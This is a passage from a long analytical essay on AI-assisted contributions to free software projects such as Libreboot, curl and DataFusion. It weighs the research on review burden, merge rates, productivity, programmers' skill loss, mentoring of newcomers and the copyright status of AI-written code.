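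Lamb, who helps maintain DataFusion, had always tried to give newcomers a proper review because a pull request showed that they had made the effort to learn the project. Pull requests stopped being reliable evidence of that effort, and asking contributors questions didn't help much. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes getting replies within minutes that appeared to be unedited AI output. Lamb could have questioned a model directly, so going through a contributor only added work.

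LibreLane is a small chip-design project run mostly by volunteers. Its maintainers wanted to be fair to contributors, so they sometimes spent "a good hour" reviewing code they could not merge, according to the project's *Large Language Model Contribution Policy*.

### A break-even example

Suppose maintainers spend one hour on each patch they reject, as LibreLane's sometimes did, and two hours on each patch they accept, because it needs corrections and testing. Suppose also that an accepted patch does a job that would have taken a maintainer six hours. Each accepted patch then saves four hours, and each rejected one costs one hour. If p is the share of patches that the maintainers accept, they break even when

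4p = 1 − p, which gives p = 20%.

If they accept two patches out of 20, they save eight hours and lose 18. If they accept six, they save 24 hours and lose 14. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Cost of a rejected patch | Saving from an accepted patch | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 4 hours | 20% |
| Maintainers reject bad patches in 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 hours | 4% |
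| A maintainer could do the job in 3 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| Later faults cost 1 hour per accepted patch, on average | 1 hour | 3 hours | 25% |

AI can also reduce the time a maintainer saves by accepting a stranger's patch. If the maintainer can use a model to do the six-hour job in two hours, including checking the result, an accepted patch saves no time, and reviewing rejected patches still takes time.

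The example includes only maintainers' time. Users may benefit from a fix that no maintainer would have written. A newcomer whose first patch was poor may also become a regular contributor, which is partly why Lamb used to give newcomers priority.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with "slop" or a similar term in the title or label. After removing false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

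Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had pull requests labelled as slop, and two projects accounted for about 42% of the 1,786 found. That count is a lower bound, because many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them. The projects merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. This rate is weak evidence about AI-written patches in general, since maintainers had already singled these out as slop.

In the study, half of the unmerged pull requests were closed within about six and a half hours, and a typical one had a single comment. These figures include waiting time and don't show how long anyone spent reading, but they suggest that maintainers often reject obvious slop quickly. Quick rejection would considerably lower the break-even rate in the example.

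Blocking a few prolific accounts would not solve the problem in these projects, because the pull requests came from 1,074 authors, most of whom had opened only one. About 14% disclosed their use of AI at the outset. Only 4% protested when a maintainer flagged or closed their work, so false accusations were probably uncommon, although some people may have left without protesting.

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests a wider problem. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work. The survey supports Rowe's point about burnout better than the point about worthless patches,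 because the estimate counts good AI-written patches together with bad ones.

### Acceptance depends on who runs the agent

Acceptance rates for AI agents are much higher overall. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by five coding agents. Projects merged 71.5% of them, rejected 21.6% and had not yet decided on the rest. The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex but 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. Acceptance also varied by task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives rates of 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements.

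An acceptance rate of 71.5% is far above every break-even rate in the example. But many people running these agents were probably working on their own projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, found that projects with a record of accepting nearly all work from agents merged 96% of Codex's fixes. In 97% of those merges, no third party had reviewed the code. Projects rejected 94% of the 47 fixes that came from accounts with no recorded connection to the project.

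Those 47 fixes are closer to the unsolicited patches that Rowe complains about. The sample is small, and 42 of the fixes came from bot accounts, so people who introduce themselves and explain their work may have more of their patches accepted. Still, with an acceptance rate of about 6%, the patches in the example would save maintainers time only if they could reject the bad ones quickly. Given these numbers, Rowe's decision to accept AI-assisted work from trusted professionals makes sense.

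*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that earlier research found projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than human-written ones from the same contributors. Comparing work by the same people largely removes the difference between insiders and strangers, so projects seem to find more to reject in AI-written work even when they know the person sending it.

The amount of review these pull requests need is harder to measure. Projects typically decided on Codex's pull requests in under an hour and on Copilot's in 13 hours, but a pull request may spend most of that time waiting. Copilot's pull requests also received an average of 4.94 reviews each, compared with 1.39 for Codex's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests and concluded that merge rates alone don't show how capable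 an agent is. Projects usually merged work from Codex and Cursor with very little discussion.

Reviewers have become more careful with agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the overall share of these that received no review fell from more than half to about 12% by February 2026, while the share for human pull requests stayed at around 14%.

### Faults that appear after merging

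Acceptance studies don't follow patches after they are merged, so they can't show how many later caused trouble. To measure a defect rate for AI-written code, researchers would need to track those patches for months or years and compare them with human patches of similar difficulty. Without such figures, the extra hour in the example's last row is a guess.

DataFusion is an example of how AI contributions can create work for maintainers. Several contributors sent patches for subqueries, which are database queries nested inside other queries. Each patch handled one special case and introduced bugs that made the program return wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting such patches and began designing a general solution. Lamb says that people also write patches that treat a symptom rather than its cause, but agents let many more contributors send them.

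Careful review can prevent some of this. One pull request to DataFusion began with more than 1,200 changed lines, which made its effect on the program hard to check. After several rounds of changes, the maintainers merged a version with 191 lines. This was a good result, but it took reviewing time that volunteers are short of. Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests after an AI reviewer has done so, apparently without much checking of their own.

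### Whether AI makes experienced developers faster

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced free software developers working on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison explains that METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have changed so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

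METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, so AI may not have sped up either group.

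Becker and colleagues call the results an unreliable signal and think the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that participants worked faster with a newer model than with an older one. They spent up to eight hours making a program for training AI models run faster. Some used Claude Opus 4.6, the model Heymans started with on the ThinkPad X61, and others used the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models on one task and had no group working without AI.

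In the Linux Foundation survey, developers who used AI estimated that it roughly halved their coding time and cut reviewing time by more than 40%. Such estimates are often unreliable. The developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But if AI does speed up reviewing less than coding, faster contributors will still lengthen the review queue.

### What current models can do and what strangers send

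The best models can now write code that meets demanding maintainers' standards on many difficult tasks. The coding company Cognition tests this with FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 20 maintainers created the original tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each.

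Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and higher standards. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% in October, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A solution gets zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would treat as essential, and otherwise earns points for how well it meets the full list of criteria, so the average score is not a merge rate. Because no solution can score more than 100%, an average of 49.1% means Fable 5.2 met the essential requirements on at least about half the tasks, and perhaps many more.

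METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three projects. The maintainers judged about half of those that had passed automated tests not good enough to merge, The Decoder reports. But according to LeadDev, they also approved only 68% of the human-written patches mixed in with the AI ones, though all the human patches were known to be good. The AI patches came from 2024 and 2025 models, so today's models would probably do better.

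A benchmark measures how well a model solves a problem that a maintainer has chosen, but strangers choose their own problems and may use a cheaper model or send the result without reading it. Many of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied failed for reasons unrelated to programming skill. Maintainers closed 76 as duplicates of other pull requests and 92 because they saw no value in the change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) also lists duplicates and unwanted features among the main reasons projects rejected agents' work after reviewing it.

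A better model could check for duplicates if asked, and might refuse to produce a pointless patch. It still could not account for plans that the maintainers had never written down. It also would not reduce the number of patches, and curl's experience shows that even good submissions can overwhelm a project.

### How curl's complaint changed

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, installed on billions of devices. In 2025 its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was one of the best-known critics of AI slop. People were sending the project reports of security flaws that a chatbot had invented, some of them in functions that did not exist. At the worst point, fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, a talk by Stenberg. The project had been paying rewards for genuine reports and ended them on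 1 February 2026.

By April, Stenberg had written in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, even though nearly every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability, a rate at least as high as before AI, and many others identified ordinary bugs. The end of the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

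The workload grew anyway. In May, Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) described more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had raised concerns for the first time. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he told a technical meeting that each report took hours or days to assess, and that better reports took longer than nonsensical ones, which are easy to dismiss.

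Some people advised Stenberg to ignore everything made with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. curl could refuse AI-written patches, but a similar rule for security reports would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's free scanning service sent to curl on 5 November. Curl's developers confirmed five and classified 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. The scanner had found 41 genuine problems, but a person usually still had to work out the fix, and eleven remained unfixed after almost two weeks.

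Curl's maintainers had to do this work, which benefited its users. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, and many of the fixes will therefore prevent few real failures. He has considered leaving the scanning programme if its findings remain this minor.

In October, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones of mixed quality, according to *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026. DataFusion allows three for each contributor who doesn't have permission to merge code. Curl's limit applies whether or not a contributor used AI, so the project doesn't have to detect AI use. Libreboot could adopt the same rule without reopening the dispute about its ban.

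### Work that nobody had time for

AI has also been very useful to free software projects. Engineers at the security company Aisle examined curl with AI tools for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that this is more than any other person or group has found in curl. Aisle's employees also contributed several dozen changes to the code. This was much more useful than a list of findings alone, because skilled people checked the results and helped with the repairs.

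Curl has gained other contributors too. In *Daniel's week*, 21 November 2026, Stenberg reports that the project had merged code from more than 200 people so far that year, its highest number in any year, and that many of them had used AI. Volunteers were submitting fixes for bugs that AI had found. Stenberg was spending more time on review as a result, but considered that a good thing because the development team was growing.

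Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a free component for building terminal programs, is more enthusiastic. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the project's pull requests now involve AI. Early AI-written fixes were not worth merging, but most are now roughly right. Users who once only reported a bug now send a patch with it. Like the X61 port, many of these fixes might never have existed without AI.

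SwiftTerm's contributors usually send patches for problems they ran into while using it. That makes their work more valuable than that of people who look for bugs in projects they don't use. Lamb reached a similar conclusion at DataFusion and plans to give the most attention to people who use the software.

de Icaza also has two AI systems review each patch before reading it line by line. They often find design flaws that would take a person hours to trace. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI to help vet contributions. At curl, AI reviewers regularly find a problem or two after the human reviewers have finished, but Stenberg says they miss things that people catch and cannot replace them. Used this way, AI reduces the cost of a bad patch in the example, although somebody still has to read the AI's comments and decide whether they are right.

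Bans can also keep out useful work. de Icaza sent the Godot game engine a small bug fix that was already in use elsewhere and disclosed AI's role in it. Godot rejected the fix under its AI rules. It was one of 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team had made to its own copy of Godot, and the others may now stay there. Godot's reviewers could not have known in advance that this patch was better than most, and the rules are meant to spare them from reading everything to find out.

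### AI scrapers

Rowe also complains about a separate burden, the web scrapers that AI companies use to collect text and code from websites. OpenNET, reporting on the Libreboot essay, adds that its own server received bot requests from more than a million internet addresses in one day, none of which sent more than a few dozen. Websites commonly block any address that sends too many requests, but a limit low enough to stop these bots would also block ordinary readers.

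If each address sent ten requests on average, the server had to answer about ten million requests that day, or about 116 per second. According to another OpenNET headline, bots make 98% of all requests to git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's source code. Neither figure separates AI companies' scrapers from other bots, though OpenNET gives the count from its own server as an example of AI scraping. According to OpenNET's summary of Rowe's essay, the scrapers pose as ordinary visitors and ignore robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask bots to stay away from certain pages.

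A contribution policy does not reduce this traffic. Scrapers copy whatever is public, including code from projects that ban AI, and their operators may even prefer human-written code. Libreboot's servers would have received the same requests under the October ban as under the policy that replaced it.

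## Whether relying on AI weakens programmers' skills

In the November essay, according to OpenNET, Rowe compares developers who rely on AI to pupils who copy their homework, and says these developers stop thinking and lose the ability to understand code or solve unusual problems. Linuxiac also reports that Rowe criticizes AI's effect on skill development. Neither report names any research that Rowe relied on.

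A developer losing the ability to understand code is different from a pupil failing to learn because they copied. Researchers have mostly studied learning, often in experiments lasting an hour or two, and have hardly tested whether professional programmers lose skills. People may also think they understand AI-written code when they don't, which matters to Libreboot because Rowe is willing to accept such code from contributors who understand every line.

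### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

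The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about once in a hundred trials. Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. Its chart shows the second figure closer to 65%, which better fits the 4.15-point gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance.

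The groups differed most on debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years, and people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result may apply to experienced programmers who are new to firmware as well as to students.

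Within the AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
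| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked the AI for explanations did about as well as those who had no AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked follow-up questions may have been keener learners anyway.

Other researchers have avoided this problem by assigning participants the kind of help they get. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a trial in high school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Pupils with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got grades that were 48% better in practice but 17% worse in exams without AI. Pupils whose AI tutor gave only hints also did better in practice, and their exam grades were no worse. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial with 54 people learning to program. One group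 had an unrestricted chatbot, and the other two had AI tutors that did not give complete solutions. The group that gained most had a restricted tutor and a workbench for running and correcting their own code.

Requiring novice programmers to explain AI-written code before they add it to their program may help them repair it later. In the experiment behind *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), a score based on failures to repair the code fell from 69.3 to 27.6 when novices had to give these explanations, which took only 14.2 minutes. The whole session was two hours long, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last.

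These results suggest that Rowe's comparison fits people who use AI-generated code without studying it, but not someone who asks a model why a memory controller needs a particular setting and then writes the code themselves. The October ban prohibited both uses of AI.

Some of these experiments used models that are now far out of date. A better model would probably have made the Trio tasks easier, but would not necessarily have helped anyone learn. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because people no longer have to think through a series of questions. In an experiment consistent with this, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot, and those with the agent could recall and explain much less of their own code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) summarises that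 study and others on how well people understand AI-written code.

Long-term data are harder to interpret. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these signs markedly more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points, when the average gain was roughly 300. Among people who had also reached one of two elite contests that forbid AI, the difference was smaller and may have been due to chance.

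Yao's explanation is that people who qualify for the contests use AI to support their practice, while many others use it as a substitute. That is plausible, but people may also solve more problems on the first attempt because they choose easier ones, which would slow their progress even if they didn't use AI. The pattern also didn't become more common exactly when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out.

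*PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, learners spent much less time on problems that AI could do for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests. This pattern resembles copying homework more closely than anything in the studies of programmers does.

### Do experienced programmers lose skills?

To find out whether relying on AI weakens programmers' skills, researchers could test professionals without AI before and after they work with it for a year or two, and compare them with a similar group who did not use it. Nobody seems to have published such a study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence from software engineering as limited to self-reports and industry data on tool use.

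Two long studies of programmers report how they worked with AI, but not whether their skills weakened. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of detailed records from the editing software of 800 developers. The AI users produced much more code and also deleted much more, but the records cannot show how well they would have worked without AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted somewhat towards checking it. They may be getting less practice at coding and more at reviewing. The questionnaires also asked about skill development, but the paper does not report the answers.

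Some programmers believe their skills are eroding. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that 28.4% of respondents felt this way in a survey of 116 people. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Lee and colleagues found that office workers who used AI frequently reported less mental effort and a shift from doing work to overseeing it. But less effort is not the same as less ability, and people can misjudge their own decline as easily as their own progress.

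The best-known evidence of lost skills comes from medicine. In one study, after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, experienced doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often such growths appear. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points out that the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

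In an MIT Media Lab study that became well known for the phrase "cognitive debt", Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. The ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that final session. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. The study compared how people write essays with and without ChatGPT, so even if its findings are right, they don't show that anybody lost the ability to write one.

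Some studies suggest instead that using AI can improve people's skills. Yao mentions call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from it. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had worked with AI did better than a comparison group on a later task without it. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of their results were either good or poor.

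The evidence for this part of Rowe's complaint is weak. There is no good estimate of how much skill professional programmers lose by relying on AI, how quickly they lose it or how easily they could regain it. It is still reasonable to expect that people get worse at things they stop practising, and a programmer who never debugs will probably be slower at it after five years.

### Thinking you understand the code

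Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers were poor at judging whether the assertions were correct and complete, and too confident in their answers. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. Reading an explanation may therefore help less than asking questions and trying things out, as the more successful people in the Trio trial did.

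Oertel and colleagues tested how well people knew code they had just produced. Their 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with a chatbot, without knowing that a test would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, such as changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

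On average, participants searched their own code for errors 20% faster and found 11% more of them. Only 36% said they understood their own code better. The others may have overestimated how well they understood the AI-written code, but the average difference was modest enough that many of them could have been right. Understanding was significantly worse among people who relied heavily on the chatbot and put little effort into the task. Each piece of code was a single method, a small named unit of a program, so these results may understate how hard it is to understand something as large as a laptop port.

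The Trio trial is more reassuring. The people without AI learned more and also rated their own learning higher, so the AI users seem to have had some idea that they had learned less.

Working code also does not prove that its author understands it. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar web application. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few tests but explained the code well. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work tended to spend the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few for general conclusions, but the developer who could not explain the solution is the sort of contributor Rowe wants to keep out, and the code alone would not have revealed that lack of understanding.

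In the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey, only 25% of programmers said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and nearly all had accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read carefully reported this less often, but careful reading may not be the reason, because more skilled programmers may both read more and make fewer mistakes. Still, three quarters of the respondents would usually fail Rowe's condition unless they read the code properly before submitting it.

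### Have programmers always lost skills to their tools?

New tools have often made old skills unnecessary. Compilers, for example, spared most programmers from writing assembly language, and few people consider this a disaster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* contrasts small studies suggesting that AI weakens skills with a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. According to Yao, practising with computers raised chess players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

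Yao also explains why the chess example may not apply to programming. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think about every move, while a coding assistant can replace the person who is supposed to be practising. Surgery is a closer parallel. When robots let a senior surgeon control more of an operation alone, trainees had less to do and the usual ways of learning the job stopped working.

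Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is always available and reliable. Firmware developers can count on that less than most programmers. If a laptop fails before its memory works, the screen stays dark and there is no operating system to save an error message. Someone has to connect another computer, capture any output the firmware sent before it stopped, and work out whether the fault lies in the code, the settings or the hardware. They may then have to attach clips to the flash chip and write the old firmware back. Firmware developers are also among the few programmers who still need assembly language, which they use for the first steps after power-on and for studying a manufacturer's program.

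An AI agent can do part of this work by reading the captured messages on the second computer, suggesting a cause and preparing another version to try. But Heymans had to correct the model repeatedly during the X61 port. Newer models would probably need less correction. If they became reliable enough that a person only had to attach the cables, this reply would be much weaker.

The experiments don't settle whether relying on AI weakens firmware developers' skills, because none of them tested firmware work. Participants worked with Python, Java or web applications on computers that started normally. The Trio trial found the largest gap between AI users and other participants in debugging, the skill a firmware developer needs most when a machine won't start. AI users might do even worse on a dead laptop, because it may not show the error messages a Trio programmer gets.

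### Training the next maintainers

Free software projects usually find new maintainers among people who sent a small fix and kept contributing. AI could disrupt this even if existing maintainers lost no skill. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied AI's effect on Google Summer of Code, a programme in which free software projects mentor paid newcomers. They read every thread on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers.

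Some newcomers had completed tasks without learning what the tasks were supposed to teach. One mentor chose an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the standard program for recording changes to code, or run basic commands. Another newcomer told a mentor that they couldn't send any more work until their AI allowance renewed. Mentors worried that people were skipping the debugging that would have developed their judgement. One remembered debugging with a newcomer as hard work that had helped both of them grow.

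Xing and colleagues relied on mentors' accounts and did not interview any newcomers. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to write to the mailing list. Mentors found AI useful for introducing people to a project and giving them quick feedback. But checking work took time away from teaching, and one organisation left the programme because it could not handle the extra load.

Mentors found it nearly impossible to enforce rules about who had written the code. Rules requiring newcomers to understand their code worked better, because a mentor could ask a newcomer to explain a decision and teach them something in the same conversation. Xing and colleagues recommend these rules for this reason, though they did not compare how much newcomers learned under different rules. Some newcomers answered mentors' questions with more AI-written text, so a few mentors watched applicants write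 code on a shared screen.

Libreboot is more vulnerable to skill loss than a large project because it depends on Rowe and a few regular helpers. If one of coreboot's many developers forgets how to debug memory initialisation, somebody else can probably do it. Accepting help from trusted professionals makes sense in the short term, since the evidence that relying on AI weakens their skills is weak, but it does nothing to train more of them. Heymans came to coreboot through Libreboot, and somebody who starts that way today could let an AI agent do all the work.

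A ban would protect newcomers' learning only if they obeyed it. In an early pilot of the Trio trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. These were paid participants on a website, and volunteers who care about Libreboot might be more likely to comply. The project would still lose the newcomers who used AI to ask sensible questions.

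Rowe's condition that contributors understand every line fits the research better than the ban did, provided that someone checks their understanding. A good exercise for newcomers would be to find out why a particular machine fails to start, try a repair and describe what happened at each step. Libreboot has plenty of suitable hardware, including the many Chromebooks that Rowe had not tested before release 26.10. An owner could use AI to understand the code but would still have to connect the cables, watch the machine fail and learn how to recover it. Newcomers would need help from Rowe or another maintainer, and Libreboot's maintainers have very little time to spare.

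## Whether AI-written code can be free software

Rowe considers the freedom that code gives users more important than its origin, but this view assumes that AI-written code is free. A free licence is permission from the copyright owner, and AI-written code may have no owner, or it may belong to somebody the contributor has never heard of.

If nobody owns a piece of AI-written code, nobody can stop people from using, studying, changing and sharing it. But if the code copies a program that belongs to someone else, the contributor had no right to license it, and the owner could demand that Libreboot stop distributing it.

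### How free licences depend on copyright

A programmer normally gets copyright automatically by writing a program, and other people then need permission to copy, change or distribute it. A free licence gives everyone that permission in advance, usually with conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and BSD require little more than keeping the author's name and the licence text with the code. EDK2 uses a permissive licence.

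Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes the program, changed or not, to pass on the same freedoms and provide the source code. Coreboot uses the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). A manufacturer that sells laptops with its own version of coreboot must therefore offer buyers the source code, including its changes. If it refuses, it loses its permission to distribute coreboot and infringes copyright. Without copyright, the manufacturer could legally keep its changes secret.

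### Who owns code that a model wrote

In the United States, an AI system cannot be an author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its author, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which left the ruling in place without deciding the question itself.

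The law is less settled for a person who uses AI. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that copyright covers AI output only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Creatively changing or arranging the output can qualify, but prompts alone cannot. The full report limits the point about prompts to "current generally available technology", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), so the agency could change its position.

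A court could also overrule the Copyright Office. Jason Allen made a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney and refused to exclude the generated parts from his copyright claim, so the Office rejected the claim, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued in Colorado, and the case was still pending in late May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) suggested that it might clarify how much protection a person can get. A ruling would not bind courts elsewhere, but it could influence how they treat programmers who direct a model with prompts.

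In the agency's view, someone who submits a model's patch unchanged owns none of it, but would own at least their reorganisation if they substantially reorganised the code. Corrections are harder to classify. Some that Heymans made during the X61 port, such as supplying the right memory speeds, took expertise but left no room for creative choice.

In *AI has no copyright?*, the copyright scholar Guadamuz (2026) doubts that the matter is as settled as many people think, and notes that the famous cases are all American. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, protected computer-generated works with no human author, although the government later consulted on removing that protection. Guadamuz also considers what would follow if AI-written code had no copyright. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, so much of a very profitable industry's work would be in the public domain.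 This is a good reason to expect pressure on the law, but it doesn't show how courts will rule.

Code that nobody holds the copyright to would still be free for Libreboot's users, because the Free Software Foundation counts a public-domain program as free software if its source code is available. But copyleft wouldn't apply to that code, so a manufacturer could take such a driver from coreboot, improve it and keep the improvements secret. At present that would seldom be worth the trouble, because the driver depends on code that people wrote, and the GPL still applies to that code.

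The problem would grow with the share of AI-written code. To enforce the GPL, coreboot's developers would have to show that the manufacturer copied something a person wrote. That could be hard to prove years later if contributors didn't record where they used AI.

### Whether the output copies other people's code

Companies train coding models on huge amounts of public code, and the models sometimes reproduce it. In a lawsuit against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, programmers gave examples of the coding assistant Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their work. Someone who adds such a copy to coreboot may break the original code's licence without knowing the original exists.

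Asahi Linux considers infringement highly likely. In *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, Ellie (2026) told the Linux kernel's developers that they seemed to be taking in snippets "from unknown sources of unknown licensing at an increasing rate". Ellie linked to research on copying by language models but gave no rate of copying for the kernel, and nobody seems to have measured one for firmware.

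Even a low rate of copying could matter. Suppose a fifth of the 1,251 changes in coreboot 26.09 were AI-written, and one in a hundred of those contained a copied passage long enough for copyright to cover. The release would then contain two or three such passages. Coreboot's reviewers would be unlikely to find them by reading the code, because the originals could be anywhere on the internet.

The lawsuit against GitHub has not settled whether such copying is legal. In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected the programmers' claim under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. That section prohibits removing or altering copyright information such as an author's name. The court held in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot creates new works that never contained this information, rather than removing it from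 an existing work. The judges declined to consider a separate theory about the training data because the programmers had not raised it properly.

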